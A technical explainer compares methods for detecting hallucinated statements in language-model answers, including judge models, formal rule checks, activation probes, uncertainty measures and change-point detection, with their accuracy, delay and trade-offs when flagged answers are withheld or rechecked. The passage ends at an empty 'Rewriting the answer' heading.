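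OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* documentation describes a ready-made guardrail in which a judge model searches the operator's uploaded documents for passages relevant to the answer's factual claims. The model then returns a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The guardrail flags the answer when the confidence reaches a threshold, and OpenAI suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7.

OpenAI tested it on 300 statements about financial filings by Microsoft, Oracle and Ford. The filings clearly contradicted or failed to support half of the statements. The other half were supported or made no checkable claim. OpenAI repeated the test with smaller and larger document collections, but the delays in the table are for the 3-megabyte collection of 15 filings.

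| Judge model | P50 | P95 | AUC, 1 MB | AUC, 3 MB | AUC, 11 MB | AUC, 105 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (default) | 7.1 s | 43.2 s | 0.914 | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.802 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1 s | 33.5 s | 0.907 | 0.870 | 0.846 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.0 s | 59.3 s | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.909 |
| GPT-5 | 34.1 s | 525.9 s | 0.847 | 0.854 | 0.814 | 0.866 |

Even the fastest judges typically take longer than a chat model needs to write a short answer. One check in twenty takes over 43 seconds with the default model and nearly nine minutes with GPT-5. These 95th-percentile figures are imprecise because, with 300 statements, each depends on about 15 slow requests. GPT-5's fell to 76 seconds on the 11-megabyte collection before rising to 645 on the largest. Still, any application that uses this guardrail needs a time limit and a plan for checks that exceed it. OpenAI reports that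 turning off the written explanation cuts the median delay by 40% on average, with no loss of accuracy.

As a judge, GPT-5 was slower than GPT-5-mini and had a lower AUC at every collection size. OpenAI does not explain why. Both models date from 2025, and OpenAI has released several generations since, so the ranking may no longer hold. The guardrail's published results stop at GPT-5, so an operator who picks a newer judge will have to test it.

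For three of the four judges, accuracy fell as the collection grew. The default model's accuracy dropped from 0.914 to 0.802, although its median delay barely changed. OpenAI attributes the drop to larger collections containing more passages that resemble a claim in wording but do not show whether it is true. The fourth judge, GPT-5, got its best score on the largest collection, although OpenAI describes its performance as dropping significantly at larger scales. A separate, small collection for each subject should help if the application can select the right one.

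The test also makes flags look more trustworthy than they would be in use, because half of its statements were false. With the default model and the 3-megabyte collection, precision was 79% at 90% recall. If only 10% of the statements were false, the same judge at the same threshold would have a precision of 29%, so about seven flags in ten would be wrong. Moving the threshold may not help much. GPT-4.1's precision was the same at 80%, 90% and 95% recall, which suggests that its confidence values cluster at a few points and leave the operator few settings to choose from.

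### Rules written in formal logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks are for documents made up of rules, such as refund policies and loan conditions. Before launch, the system uses language models to turn the document into variables and if-then rules, which the operator can correct. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that a full-time employee who has worked for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave. In formal notation this becomes:

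(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)

Suppose an employee writes, "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot answers yes. The check then has two steps:

1. Several language models separately translate the exchange into the policy's variables. The question supplies the premises isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the answer supplies the claim eligibleForParentalLeave = true. If too few of the translations agree, the system reports the exchange as ambiguous.
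2. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, compares the claim with the rules. The claim is "valid" if it must be true, "invalid" if it must be false, and "satisfiable" if it could be either. Here it is valid.

The solver's logic is exact, so mistakes come from the translation or the rules. For example, a model may mistranslate "2 years" if the description of tenureMonths does not mention converting years to months.

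In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe a case in which a solver caught an error that two language models missed. A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough to visit a park in the low season. The $37.50 admission fee comes to $35.75 after a 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax. But the policy also lets visitors buy credit at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using credit reduces the discount to 25%, which raises the cost before tax to $38.13, but a senior who covers $15 of that with credit pays $35.34 in all. The solver found this combination and rated the chatbot's answer "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had wrongly judged it valid.

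An and colleagues then tested the system on 563 question-and-answer pairs, running each three times, with rules that no human had corrected. It withheld approval from 548 of 558 wrong answers (98%), but also from 962 of 1,131 correct ones (85%). They report a "soundness" of 99.4%, because only 10 of the 1,689 decisions approved a wrong answer, and a "recall" of 14.9%, which is the share of correct answers approved. A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. If an operator showed users only the approved answers, coverage would be 11% and the residual rate 5.6%. A buyer who had seen only the title of AWS's launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), would be unlikely to expect the system to withhold approval from so many correct answers.

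An ordinary LLM judge is a serious alternative. An and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times and approved an answer only if all three verdicts agreed. This judge approved 30 wrong answers instead of 10, but it also approved 32% of the correct ones, about twice as many. Better rules narrow that gap. People spent several hours correcting the rules for an airline's refund policy, which raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. That test had only 62 cases, and the people correcting the rules had used about two thirds of them.

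Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, mainly because it needs three calls to language models. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, policies with more variables take longer. The checks accept only English, and they need the complete answer, so an application can't run them on text as it streams.

### What a source check cannot see

None of these checkers can detect an error in the source itself, so the operator has to keep the documents up to date.

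Missing source material affects each design differently. HaluGate labels a factual answer "unverified" when there is no tool result. OpenAI's guardrail flags claims that its documents do not support, so it can flag a true statement because the relevant document is missing or the search failed to find it. Automated Reasoning checks leave out any claim that the policy has no variable for. In AWS's example, a student says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The system might rate this valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. It lists the parts it could not translate, but an application that reads only the overall verdict will miss them.

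Cutting a long source to fit the checker has the same effect as a missing document. Kovács and colleagues faced this problem in their code test because correct fixes often call functions defined in files outside the excerpt. They added the missing definitions to the source, since without them a checker cannot tell a real function from an invented one.

Checkers that look for matching statements can also flag correct inferences as errors. If a bank's price list gives a monthly account fee of $10, an answer that gives the yearly cost as $120 is right, but the list does not contain that figure. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two versions of another Amazon checker, which scores how well a source supports an answer. The Classic version, the default, lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences.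 The Standard version allows for reasoning and conversational phrasing. The page gives no error rates for either version, so customers can't tell from it how many wrong inferences Standard lets through. Automated Reasoning checks can derive unstated consequences, as in the park example, but only from rules and variables in the policy.

### Matching the design to the time available

The table lists published delays for checking a finished answer. The times for an ordinary LLM judge are rough estimates by vLLM's developers. The others come from tests on different hardware and texts, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

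| Design | Typical delay | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Token labeller, short source | 45–81 ms | Live chat, voice, every answer |
| Token labeller with entailment filter, 4,000–16,000 tokens of source | 156–396 ms | Live chat over long documents |
| Token labeller with a separate observer model | 81–198 ms, or a third more | Live chat where GPUs are available |
| LLM judge given the source | 0.5–5 s | Answers for which users already expect to wait |
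| Automated Reasoning checks | 5–15 s | Decisions under written rules, such as eligibility |
| LLM judge with document search | 7–34 s, with some checks far slower | Drafts, emails and reports |

Only the token labellers are fast enough to run repeatedly while the answer streams. At 50 tokens per second, a 10-token chunk takes 200 milliseconds to generate, so a labeller that needs 125 milliseconds for a 4,000-token source can keep up. With a 16,000-token source, each check takes 365 milliseconds, so chunks would have to be at least 19 tokens long. However, LettuceDetect was trained on complete answers, so operators should test how well it works on unfinished ones.

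For most applications that answer from a known document, a token labeller is the sensible starting point because it takes little compute and processes the whole source each time. A slow judge can then review only the flagged answers, which removes many false alarms without delaying the other answers. Errors that the labeller misses still go unreviewed, so where one wrong answer could make someone lose a loan or a refund, the operator should run the slow check on every answer despite the delay.

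## Detecting errors from the model's own internal signals

For many questions, a chatbot is given no document that contains the answer. A monitor can then either search for evidence, which takes seconds, or use signals that the generator already produces as it writes. Most of these signals measure the generator's uncertainty.

### Probabilities, repeated samples and activations

A language model chooses each token from a list of candidates, with a probability for each. If "1889" has a probability of 97%, no other candidate is likely. If "1962" has 30%, "1964" 25% and "1959" 20%, the date is probably a guess. Perplexity turns the probabilities of the chosen tokens into a score, and entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the candidates. Both take almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the probabilities. However, they also rise with uncertainty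 about wording. A sentence about a treaty might continue with "was signed in", "dates from" or "took effect in", which spreads the probability widely even if the date is not in doubt.

Semantic entropy ignores such differences in wording. The system puts the same question to the generator several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers that have the same meaning. In its simplest form,

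semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups. If ten answers all give the same date, the result is 0. If five give one date, three another and two a third, it is 1.03, and ten different dates give 2.30. A generator that makes the same mistake ten times also scores 0, so the method misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

Semantic entropy requires extra answers, so it takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer, according to Rathmayr and colleagues. At 50 tokens per second, generating ten extra 160-token answers one after another takes 32 seconds. Generating them in parallel with the original avoids most of that wait but not the extra computation, and the score still isn't available until all the answers are complete.

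A probe reads activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the generator computes for each token. Developers train it on answers with known errors, so it does not rely on errors coming with visible uncertainty. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, compared probes with the alternatives that need less computation and those that need more. The table gives each method's AUC for answers by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

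| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

On long factual answers, semantic entropy did no better than plain entropy, despite needing several times as much computation. The probes' lead was narrower on short answers, and it partly disappeared on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where plain entropy had an AUC of 0.94 on trivia and the linear probe 0.92. For applications that give one-line answers, token probabilities are therefore worth trying before training a probe.

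### Training a probe to find invented names and dates

A probe that scores every token needs training data with a label for every token. Obeso and colleagues got these labels by focusing on entities, such as people, organisations, places, dates and citations. An entity has a clear beginning and end in the text, whereas a claim may span a whole sentence and be complete only at its last word.

Obeso and colleagues took thousands of factual prompts, including requests for biographies, citations and accounts of court cases, and asked the generator to give as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, searched for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations, so a real but obscure person whom the search failed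 to find went into the training data as a hallucination.

A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them, though with so small a sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 72% to 92%. In a second audit, the labelling process found 729 (80.6%) of the 904 errors planted in 100 paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as errors.

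These mistakes affect how to interpret the probes' scores, because even a perfect detector would disagree with some of the labels. Suppose that half of 1,000 entities are hallucinated and that the labeller errs at random at the rates in the audit. It would mark 403 of the 500 hallucinated entities and 79 of the 500 correct ones. A perfect detector would flag all 500 hallucinated entities, including 403 of the 482 that the labeller marked (84%) and 97 of the 518 that it did not (19%). Its AUC against the labels would be (1 + 0.84 − 0.19) / 2 = 0.82, and no other share of hallucinated entities would give a noticeably higher figure.

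Yet the probes had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 against labels from the same process. Either Claude labelled ordinary answers more accurately than the passages with planted errors, or the probes partly learned to reproduce Claude's mistakes, or both. If they learned the mistakes, the AUCs overstate how well the probes find real errors, and measuring by how much would require a larger set of human labels.

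The linear probe itself is very simple. For token i, it computes

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b),

where hᵢ is the list of activations for that token, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The dot product w · hᵢ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Obeso and colleagues read the activations 95% of the way through the generator's layers, which means layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

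Scoring each token with a dot product on the generator's activations adds almost no delay, because the generator computes the activations anyway. Rathmayr and colleagues measured less than half a millisecond for a dot product of this kind, while a generator that writes 50 tokens per second spends 20 milliseconds on each token. However, the generator computes a token's activations only when it processes that token to choose the next one. The score arrives one step late, so an operator who wants to keep a flagged token off the screen has to delay the text by one token.

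Training requires a rule for what counts as a good score. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, the labeller may mark the whole phrase, although only the last two digits are wrong. A rule that demands a high score for every token in the phrase would teach the probe to flag "born" and "in". Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

L = (1 − ω) Σ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

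The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over the marked phrases. The label y is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for supported, and max pᵢ is the highest token score in a phrase. For a score p, BCE (binary cross-entropy) is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0, so it grows as the score moves away from the label. The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because ordinary words greatly outnumber entities.

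Suppose the date in "born in 2002" is wrong and the probe scores the phrase's four tokens 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token-by-token penalties are 2.30, 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, which penalizes the probe heavily for its low scores on harmless words. The phrase penalty depends only on the highest score and is 0.11. If the date were correct, the same 0.9 would give a phrase penalty of 2.30, so training pushes the probe to score every token in a supported phrase low. The weight on the phrase penalty, ω, rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe gets feedback on every token at first and later learns to focus on the highest-scoring token in each phrase.

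### Adapters that change the generator

The more accurate version of the probe also uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights inside the generator's layers. Training adjusts these weights to make errors easier for the probe to detect from the activations. The generator uses the same activations to produce text, so the adapters can also change its output.

Obeso and colleagues limited the change with a second penalty:

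total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty for change

The preferred penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's and is zero when they are identical. On Llama-3.1-8B with λ = 0.5, the divergence was only 0.0046 and the AUC was 0.890, compared with 0.854 for the linear probe. GPT-4.1, as judge, chose the adapted model's answers over the original's 52.8% of the time, so the adapters did not visibly harm quality.

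Most of their experiments, however, used a different and lighter penalty, which gave the same model an AUC of 0.894. Obeso and colleagues also noticed that some lightly penalised adapters made the generator more likely to express uncertainty. Such an adapter may reduce errors before the monitor flags anything. An operator who installs one should measure the adapted generator's error rate with the monitor switched off, to separate the adapter's effect from the monitor's.

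### What 70% recall means in a long answer

At a threshold that flags 10% of correct entities, the adapter version found 72% of hallucinated entities in Llama-3.3-70B's long factual answers, the linear probe found 65%, and semantic entropy found 39%. These rates are per entity, and a long answer contains many entities.

In a biography with 40 entities, four of them invented, the adapter version would flag about three of the invented ones and three or four of the 36 correct ones, so roughly half the flags would be wrong. Highlighting the flagged entities might still help a careful reader. Withholding every answer that contains a flag would not work at this threshold, because an answer with 40 correct entities would have only a 1.5% chance of passing (0.9⁴⁰, if the false flags are independent). Letting 90% of such answers through would require a false-positive rate of about 0.26% per entity,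 and recall would then be well below 70%. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production, partly because using them to withhold answers also blocked about half of the correct ones.

Some errors involve no invented entity. "Marie Curie won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics" names a real person, year and prize, but Albert Einstein won it. The labeller sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, which gave the probes some chance to learn to detect them. Obeso and colleagues still list such errors as a central limitation. They also did not train the probes to detect contradictions of a supplied document.

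The maths results suggest that the probes respond to something broader than invented names, since the training data contained no maths problems. The medical questions were also absent from training, and the AUCs on them matched those on the familiar prompts. The length of the training answers matters more than their subject. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of specialised probes on trivia. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than specialised ones on long answers, however many training examples they had. This is inconvenient because short answers are much cheaper to label.

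A new generator may not need many labelled answers, though. With 2,000 long answers for each of three other open models, Obeso and colleagues reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90 using adapters. For one of these models, Mistral-Small-24B, labelled answers written by Llama-3.1-8B worked about as well as its own. The team has released its data, so an operator could start from that. But all five generators date from 2024 or early 2025, so anyone who deploys a newer one should label some of its answers as a test.

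### How many tokens appear before the alarm

An AUC does not measure how much of a false statement a user reads before the monitor reacts. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treats detection as a change-point problem, familiar from factory quality control. A stream of measurements changes pattern at an unknown moment, and the task is to notice the change quickly without raising too many false alarms.

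Itkin used RAGTruth, the same collection of answers used to test LettuceDetect and Grounding Probes. He gave each detector 33 measurements per token, including statistics of the text, the generator's token probabilities and scores from an entailment model, but no activations. In the human labels, a hallucinated token follows about 0.4% of correct tokens and 90.7% of hallucinated ones, so the average hallucinated passage lasts 1 / (1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens.

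The classical method for such problems, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(Xₜ) / p₀(Xₜ)))

Xₜ is the set of measurements for token t, p₁ is their probability during a hallucination, and p₀ is their probability during correct text. The running total rises when a token's measurements are more probable under p₁ than under p₀ and falls when they are less probable, but it never drops below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

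Theory also gives a minimum for the average delay that any detector can achieve:

minimum delay ≈ ln γ / D

γ is the average number of tokens between false alarms, and D is the average evidence that each hallucinated token supplies. Itkin set γ to 100 and estimated D at 3.5, which gives 4.6 / 3.5 = 1.3 tokens. The estimate of D is rough, and another way of calculating it gives a minimum of 1.6 tokens.

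The detectors fell far short of this. The table shows their delays at the same false-alarm setting, converted to seconds assuming the generator writes 50 tokens per second.

| Detector or measure | Share of errors caught | Delay in tokens | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | – | 1.3 | 0.03 |
| Recurrent network, two versions | 24–30% | 11.5–13.4 | 0.23–0.27 |
| Boosted decision trees | 40% | 17.9 | 0.36 |
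| Linear classifier | 31% | 30.8 | 0.62 |
| Average with misses included | – | 56–66 | 1.1–1.3 |

The recurrent network, which carries information forward from token to token, was the fastest, with an average delay of 11 to 13 tokens for the errors it caught, fewer than a third of the total. Itkin also calculated an average that included the missed errors, counting the delay for each as all the tokens left in the answer after the error began. That average was between 56 and 66 tokens. The decision trees caught 40% of errors, contrary to the abstract's statement that every detector caught under a third, so a buyer who cares more about catching errors than about speed might prefer them.

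At 20 milliseconds per token, the average false passage of 11 tokens takes 220 milliseconds to generate, so even a quarter-second delay means the alarm typically goes off at about the moment the passage ends. The system can still mark or retract the passage, but it cannot keep the passage from appearing unless the operator holds back the latest text. Each token held back adds 20 milliseconds of delay, and buffering does not help with errors that the detector never flags.

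The false-alarm setting was not strict, either. It allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens, and Itkin's answers average about 120 tokens. If false alarms were independent, about 70% of entirely correct answers would trigger at least one. Reducing that share to 1% would require a per-token rate roughly a hundred times lower, and the detectors would then miss even more errors.

The recurrent network's delay was 19 tokens shorter than the linear classifier's, mostly because it judged each token better. Adding up evidence over several tokens saved only 4.5 of those 19 tokens. Recalibrating the scores could not shorten the delay, and adding information on agreement among five repeated samples did not help. Itkin suggests that activations might provide better signals. This is plausible given the AUCs Obeso and colleagues report, but they did not measure their probes' delay at a fixed false-alarm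 rate, so it is not yet known how many tokens a probe would save.

### When the generator's activations are closed

Customers without access to the generator's activations can run the finished text through an open model and probe that model's activations instead. When Obeso and colleagues applied each of their five adapter probes to the other models' answers, the AUC typically changed by only 0.02 to 0.04. Larger models were better detectors, but their answers were harder to check, probably because a small model treats true but obscure facts it never learned as inventions. A small open model checking a leading commercial one, the pairing most customers would want to use, is therefore the least favourable.

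Grounding Probes, the observer method by Rathmayr and colleagues, takes the same approach but needs a source document. It averages the observer's activations over all tokens of the answer, reduces the average to 512 numbers and applies a linear probe. It produces one score for the whole answer, so unlike Obeso and colleagues' probe, it cannot identify which phrase is doubtful.

Rathmayr and colleagues found that accuracy depends heavily on the details of this method. Activations from the middle of the observer worked best, and using the last layer lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.08. Without the reduction to 512 numbers or a similar constraint, the probe memorised its training answers. With the 14-billion-parameter observer, its AUC was almost 1 on those answers but only 0.80 on new ones. Running the observer at a different numerical precision from the one used in training lowered the AUC by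 0.02 to 0.16, so an operator who compresses the observer to save memory could lose much of the accuracy without any error message.

Asking the same four observers directly whether the answer was supported worked far less well (AUCs of 0.42 to 0.73) than reading their activations with a probe (0.88 to 0.89). Rathmayr and colleagues used one untuned prompt, so a better prompt would probably narrow the gap, but the result suggests that a small model's activations can contain useful evidence that its written verdict does not reflect.

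An observer takes 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer, and about a third longer when the LettuceDetect token labeller runs beside it on a second GPU. The labeller slowed more in that test, to 1.80 times its usual time. It usually takes 81 milliseconds, longer than the smallest observer's 60. If it slowed by the same factor beside that observer, the check would take about 146 milliseconds, compared with 108 if the labeller slowed by only a third.

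Some commercial services return token probabilities even though they hide activations. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) treats the logarithms of the 20 highest probabilities at each step as a time series and adds five summary statistics, including the entropy among the tokens that the generator did not choose. A small recurrent network with 5 million parameters processes the series forwards and backwards. It then averages the 15% of steps with the strongest response, on the assumption that errors are concentrated in a few places.

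The order of the readings mattered. On a collection of existing tests, HALT had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and correct answers) of 67%, compared with 43% for the best classifier that used only summary statistics for the whole answer. The smaller LettuceDetect model scored 64%, but the collection also counts arithmetic and logic errors as hallucinations, and LettuceDetect is not designed to detect those. On RAGTruth alone, LettuceDetect did better, with an AUC of 0.83 against HALT's 0.71.

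Answer length alone performs about as well as some detectors of this kind. Shapiro and colleagues also checked whether HALT had merely learned to recognise long answers. On their collection, length had an AUC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT.

How HALT compared with methods that use repeated samples depended heavily on the test. On questions about Wikipedia passages, HALT's AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.65 for SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with 20 further samples, and 0.55 for semantic entropy. On questions asked in conversation, HALT scored 0.65, SelfCheckGPT 0.91 and semantic entropy 0.78. On news summaries, the scores were 0.59, 0.68 and 0.47, respectively. An operator cannot rank these methods without testing them on the kind of answer the application gives.

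HALT also has to be retrained for each generator. When Shapiro and colleagues applied a detector trained on Llama 3.1-8B's probabilities to those of Qwen 2.5-7B, macro-F1 fell from 67% to 54%, compared with 51% for weighted random guessing. Training takes less than half an hour on one GPU, but the team used about 60,000 labelled answers. If a provider updates its model without notice, the detector could become nearly useless.

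HALT needs the complete answer because it reads the series in both directions. A forward-only version could run during generation, but its macro-F1 was 60%. Shapiro and colleagues publish no timings, arguing that these would vary too much between set-ups. The network is small enough that it should add little delay when the probabilities come with the answer. In the main tests, though, Llama 3.1-8B first had to produce them by processing answers that other models had written. An operator whose provider returns no probabilities would need the same extra pass, which would add delay.

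### What a delay of one or two milliseconds leaves out

The very short delays reported in research papers often cover only the last step of a longer process. For example, *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to vLLM's HaluGate, reports less than 1 millisecond per query, but this covers only the processing after generation. The system first samples ten answers to the same question. It then takes each answer's middle-layer activations and calculates a score from how they vary.

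If each answer takes 3.2 seconds to write, the 1-millisecond step accounts for about 0.03% of the time. Zeng and colleagues generate the ten answers in parallel, so the wait need not be ten times as long, but the operator still pays for nine extra answers. HalluGuard's cost is therefore closer to that of semantic entropy than to that of a linear probe. The method also needs access to activations, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

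*CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents an answer as a network of connected tokens. The connections come from the generator's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on every earlier one. The method estimates how much each connection matters for detecting errors, weakens those that seem irrelevant, and passes the resulting network to a classifier.

Kong and colleagues' method needs only one generated answer, but an attention map has an entry for every pair of tokens. A 160-token text has 25,600 entries, and a 1,600-token text has 2.56 million. Fast serving software usually avoids storing these maps, so an operator may have to slow down the generator to obtain them. A timing that starts when the maps are ready would leave out this delay. Kong and colleagues call the network computation "resource-intensive" and say it limits the method's use on long texts.

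The method's benefit over simpler designs is also uncertain. Kong and colleagues report an AUC improvement of more than 3.3% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. That figure matches their result for Qwen2-7B, where the AUC rose from 0.839 to 0.868 compared with an earlier method that left the attention maps unaltered. For Llama-2-7B, it rose only from 0.8803 to 0.8805. CausalGaze estimates the importance of each line from the classifier's error, which depends on the correct label, and a live answer has no label. Before live use, a buyer would need to know what replaces the label and whether the quoted delay includes that step.

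For a linear probe on the generator's own activations, a figure below one millisecond covers nearly all the added delay, because the generator has already computed those activations. If the probe runs on a separate observer model, the delay also includes the time the observer takes to process the text.

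## What to do with a flagged answer, and what each choice costs

A flag helps the user only once the system acts on it. The table lists the main actions from mildest to most forceful, with delays for a generator that writes 50 tokens per second. The delays for the first four actions exclude the time the monitor takes, but the figures for token blocking include it.

| Action | Added delay | Typical failure |
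|---|---|---|
| Attach a warning | None | Errors stay visible, and many warnings are wrong |
| Withhold the answer | None | Users lose correct answers |
| Send it to a slower check | 0.5–34 s, flagged answers only | The second check repeats mistakes of the first |
| Rewrite it | About 3–12 s, flagged answers only | Some correct statements become errors |
| Block the doubtful token | 5–9% for a number rule, 102–742% for a neural detector | The generator cannot write some correct words |

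### Attaching a warning

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 answers, 100 of them hallucinated, and the monitor has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The monitor flags 70 hallucinated answers and 90 correct ones. If the operator adds a warning to each flagged answer, users still see all 100 errors, 30 of them with no warning. More than half of the warnings (90 of 160) are on correct answers, and users who notice this may start to ignore the warnings.

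vLLM Semantic Router's *TruthLens* (2025), a design proposal from the project behind HaluGate, puts the delay of a check with a warning at 15 to 35 milliseconds and lists its effect on hallucinations as "awareness only". It also proposes a mode in which the generator rewrites its own answer, with 40% to 60% fewer hallucinations for 200 to 500 milliseconds of delay. These figures are projections, and the delay for rewriting is implausible. At 50 tokens per second, a generator writes only 25 tokens in 500 milliseconds, too few to rewrite most answers.

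An unnecessary warning does less harm than an unnecessary refusal, so an operator who only attaches warnings can set a lower threshold. If the monitor's score is an accurate probability that the answer is hallucinated, the best threshold is

1 / (1 + λ),

where λ is the cost of missing an error divided by the cost of a false alarm. If missing an error is nine times as costly as an unnecessary warning, the threshold should be 0.1. If it is only as costly as wrongly withholding an answer, the threshold should be 0.5. vLLM Semantic Router gives a formula that also includes prevalence, but it has the odds upside down. As hallucinations become rarer, it lowers the threshold and produces more flags, when it should do the opposite.

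### Withholding the answer

If the operator withholds the 160 flagged answers, users see 840 answers, 30 of them hallucinated. Coverage is 84%, the residual rate is 3.6%, and users lose 90 correct answers. In general,

coverage = 1 − πr − (1 − π)f

residual rate = π(1 − r) / coverage,

where π is prevalence, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate.

A vendor could advertise this same result as 70% fewer errors or as a 64% lower error rate.

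Withholding 160 answers at random would remove about 16 errors and 144 correct answers. Users would see 84 errors among 840 answers, so the error rate would still be 10%, yet the vendor could truthfully claim 16% fewer hallucinations. The error rate is therefore safer to compare than the error count, as long as the buyer also sees the coverage.

Obeso and colleagues tried withholding answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. They ran the adapter version of their probe during generation. As soon as any token scored above the threshold, the system stopped and replied that it did not know. As they lowered the threshold, Llama-3.3-70B attempted fewer questions and got a larger share of those right. The table compares no monitoring with a threshold of 0.5. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

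| Model | Questions attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 55% | 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 48% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 46% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 61% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 71% | 87% |

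Most of the drop in wrong answers comes from answering fewer questions. With the monitor on, Llama-3.3-70B answered a quarter as many questions as before, so refusing the same number at random would have removed 75% of its wrong answers, compared with the probe's 83%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, random refusals would have removed 86% and the probe removed 87%. The probe's benefit is clearer in the correct answers, since it kept 45% of Llama-3.3-70B's, while random refusals would have kept 25%.

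Obeso and colleagues estimate from these losses that meaningfully reducing hallucinations also removes about half of the correct answers, though two of the five models lost clearly more.

SimpleQA questions are also much harder than those in ordinary traffic. In an application where 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the monitor, performing as it did on Llama-3.3-70B, would withhold 492 correct answers to remove 83 wrong ones. An operator would have to choose a higher threshold and let more errors through.

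Withholding a flagged answer adds no further delay, and stopping generation early saves time. But an application that streams its text may already have shown the user part of the answer when the probe flags it.

### Sending it to a slower check

A second check can recover correct answers that the first one flagged. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) measures how well this works. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with five passages retrieved from the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines. Four search set-ups, each run three times, gave 1,920 answers.

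GPT-4.1-mini flagged 606 claims. Masimov and colleagues audited all of them by hand, and a practising internist reviewed the ones that looked like real errors. The flags were correct for 284 claims (47%). Another 235 claims agreed with the guidelines, and the rest matched another source or another version of a guideline.

They then gave the same claims and passages to GPT-5.4 as a second judge. It confirmed 82% of the real errors, but also 48% of the 235 flags on claims that agreed with the guidelines. Keeping only the flags that both models supported would raise precision from 47% to 61%. Because both models read the same passages, the second could not make up for a failed search.

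At these rates, a second check on the 160 flagged answers in the earlier example would uphold the flag on 58 of the 70 real errors and 43 of the 90 false alarms. Users would lose 43 correct answers instead of 90, but would see 42 errors instead of 30, or 4.7% of the answers shown. If the second check takes 5 seconds, the average delay rises by 0.8 seconds. The median hardly changes, because 84% of answers skip the second check, but the P95 rises by about 5 seconds.

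A second judge can also help find errors that the first one missed. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, and it disputed 11. The internist found that 3 of those 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 claims that GPT-5.4 had not disputed. The numbers are small, but disagreement between judges looks like a sensible way to choose which claims a person should review.

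### Rewriting the answer

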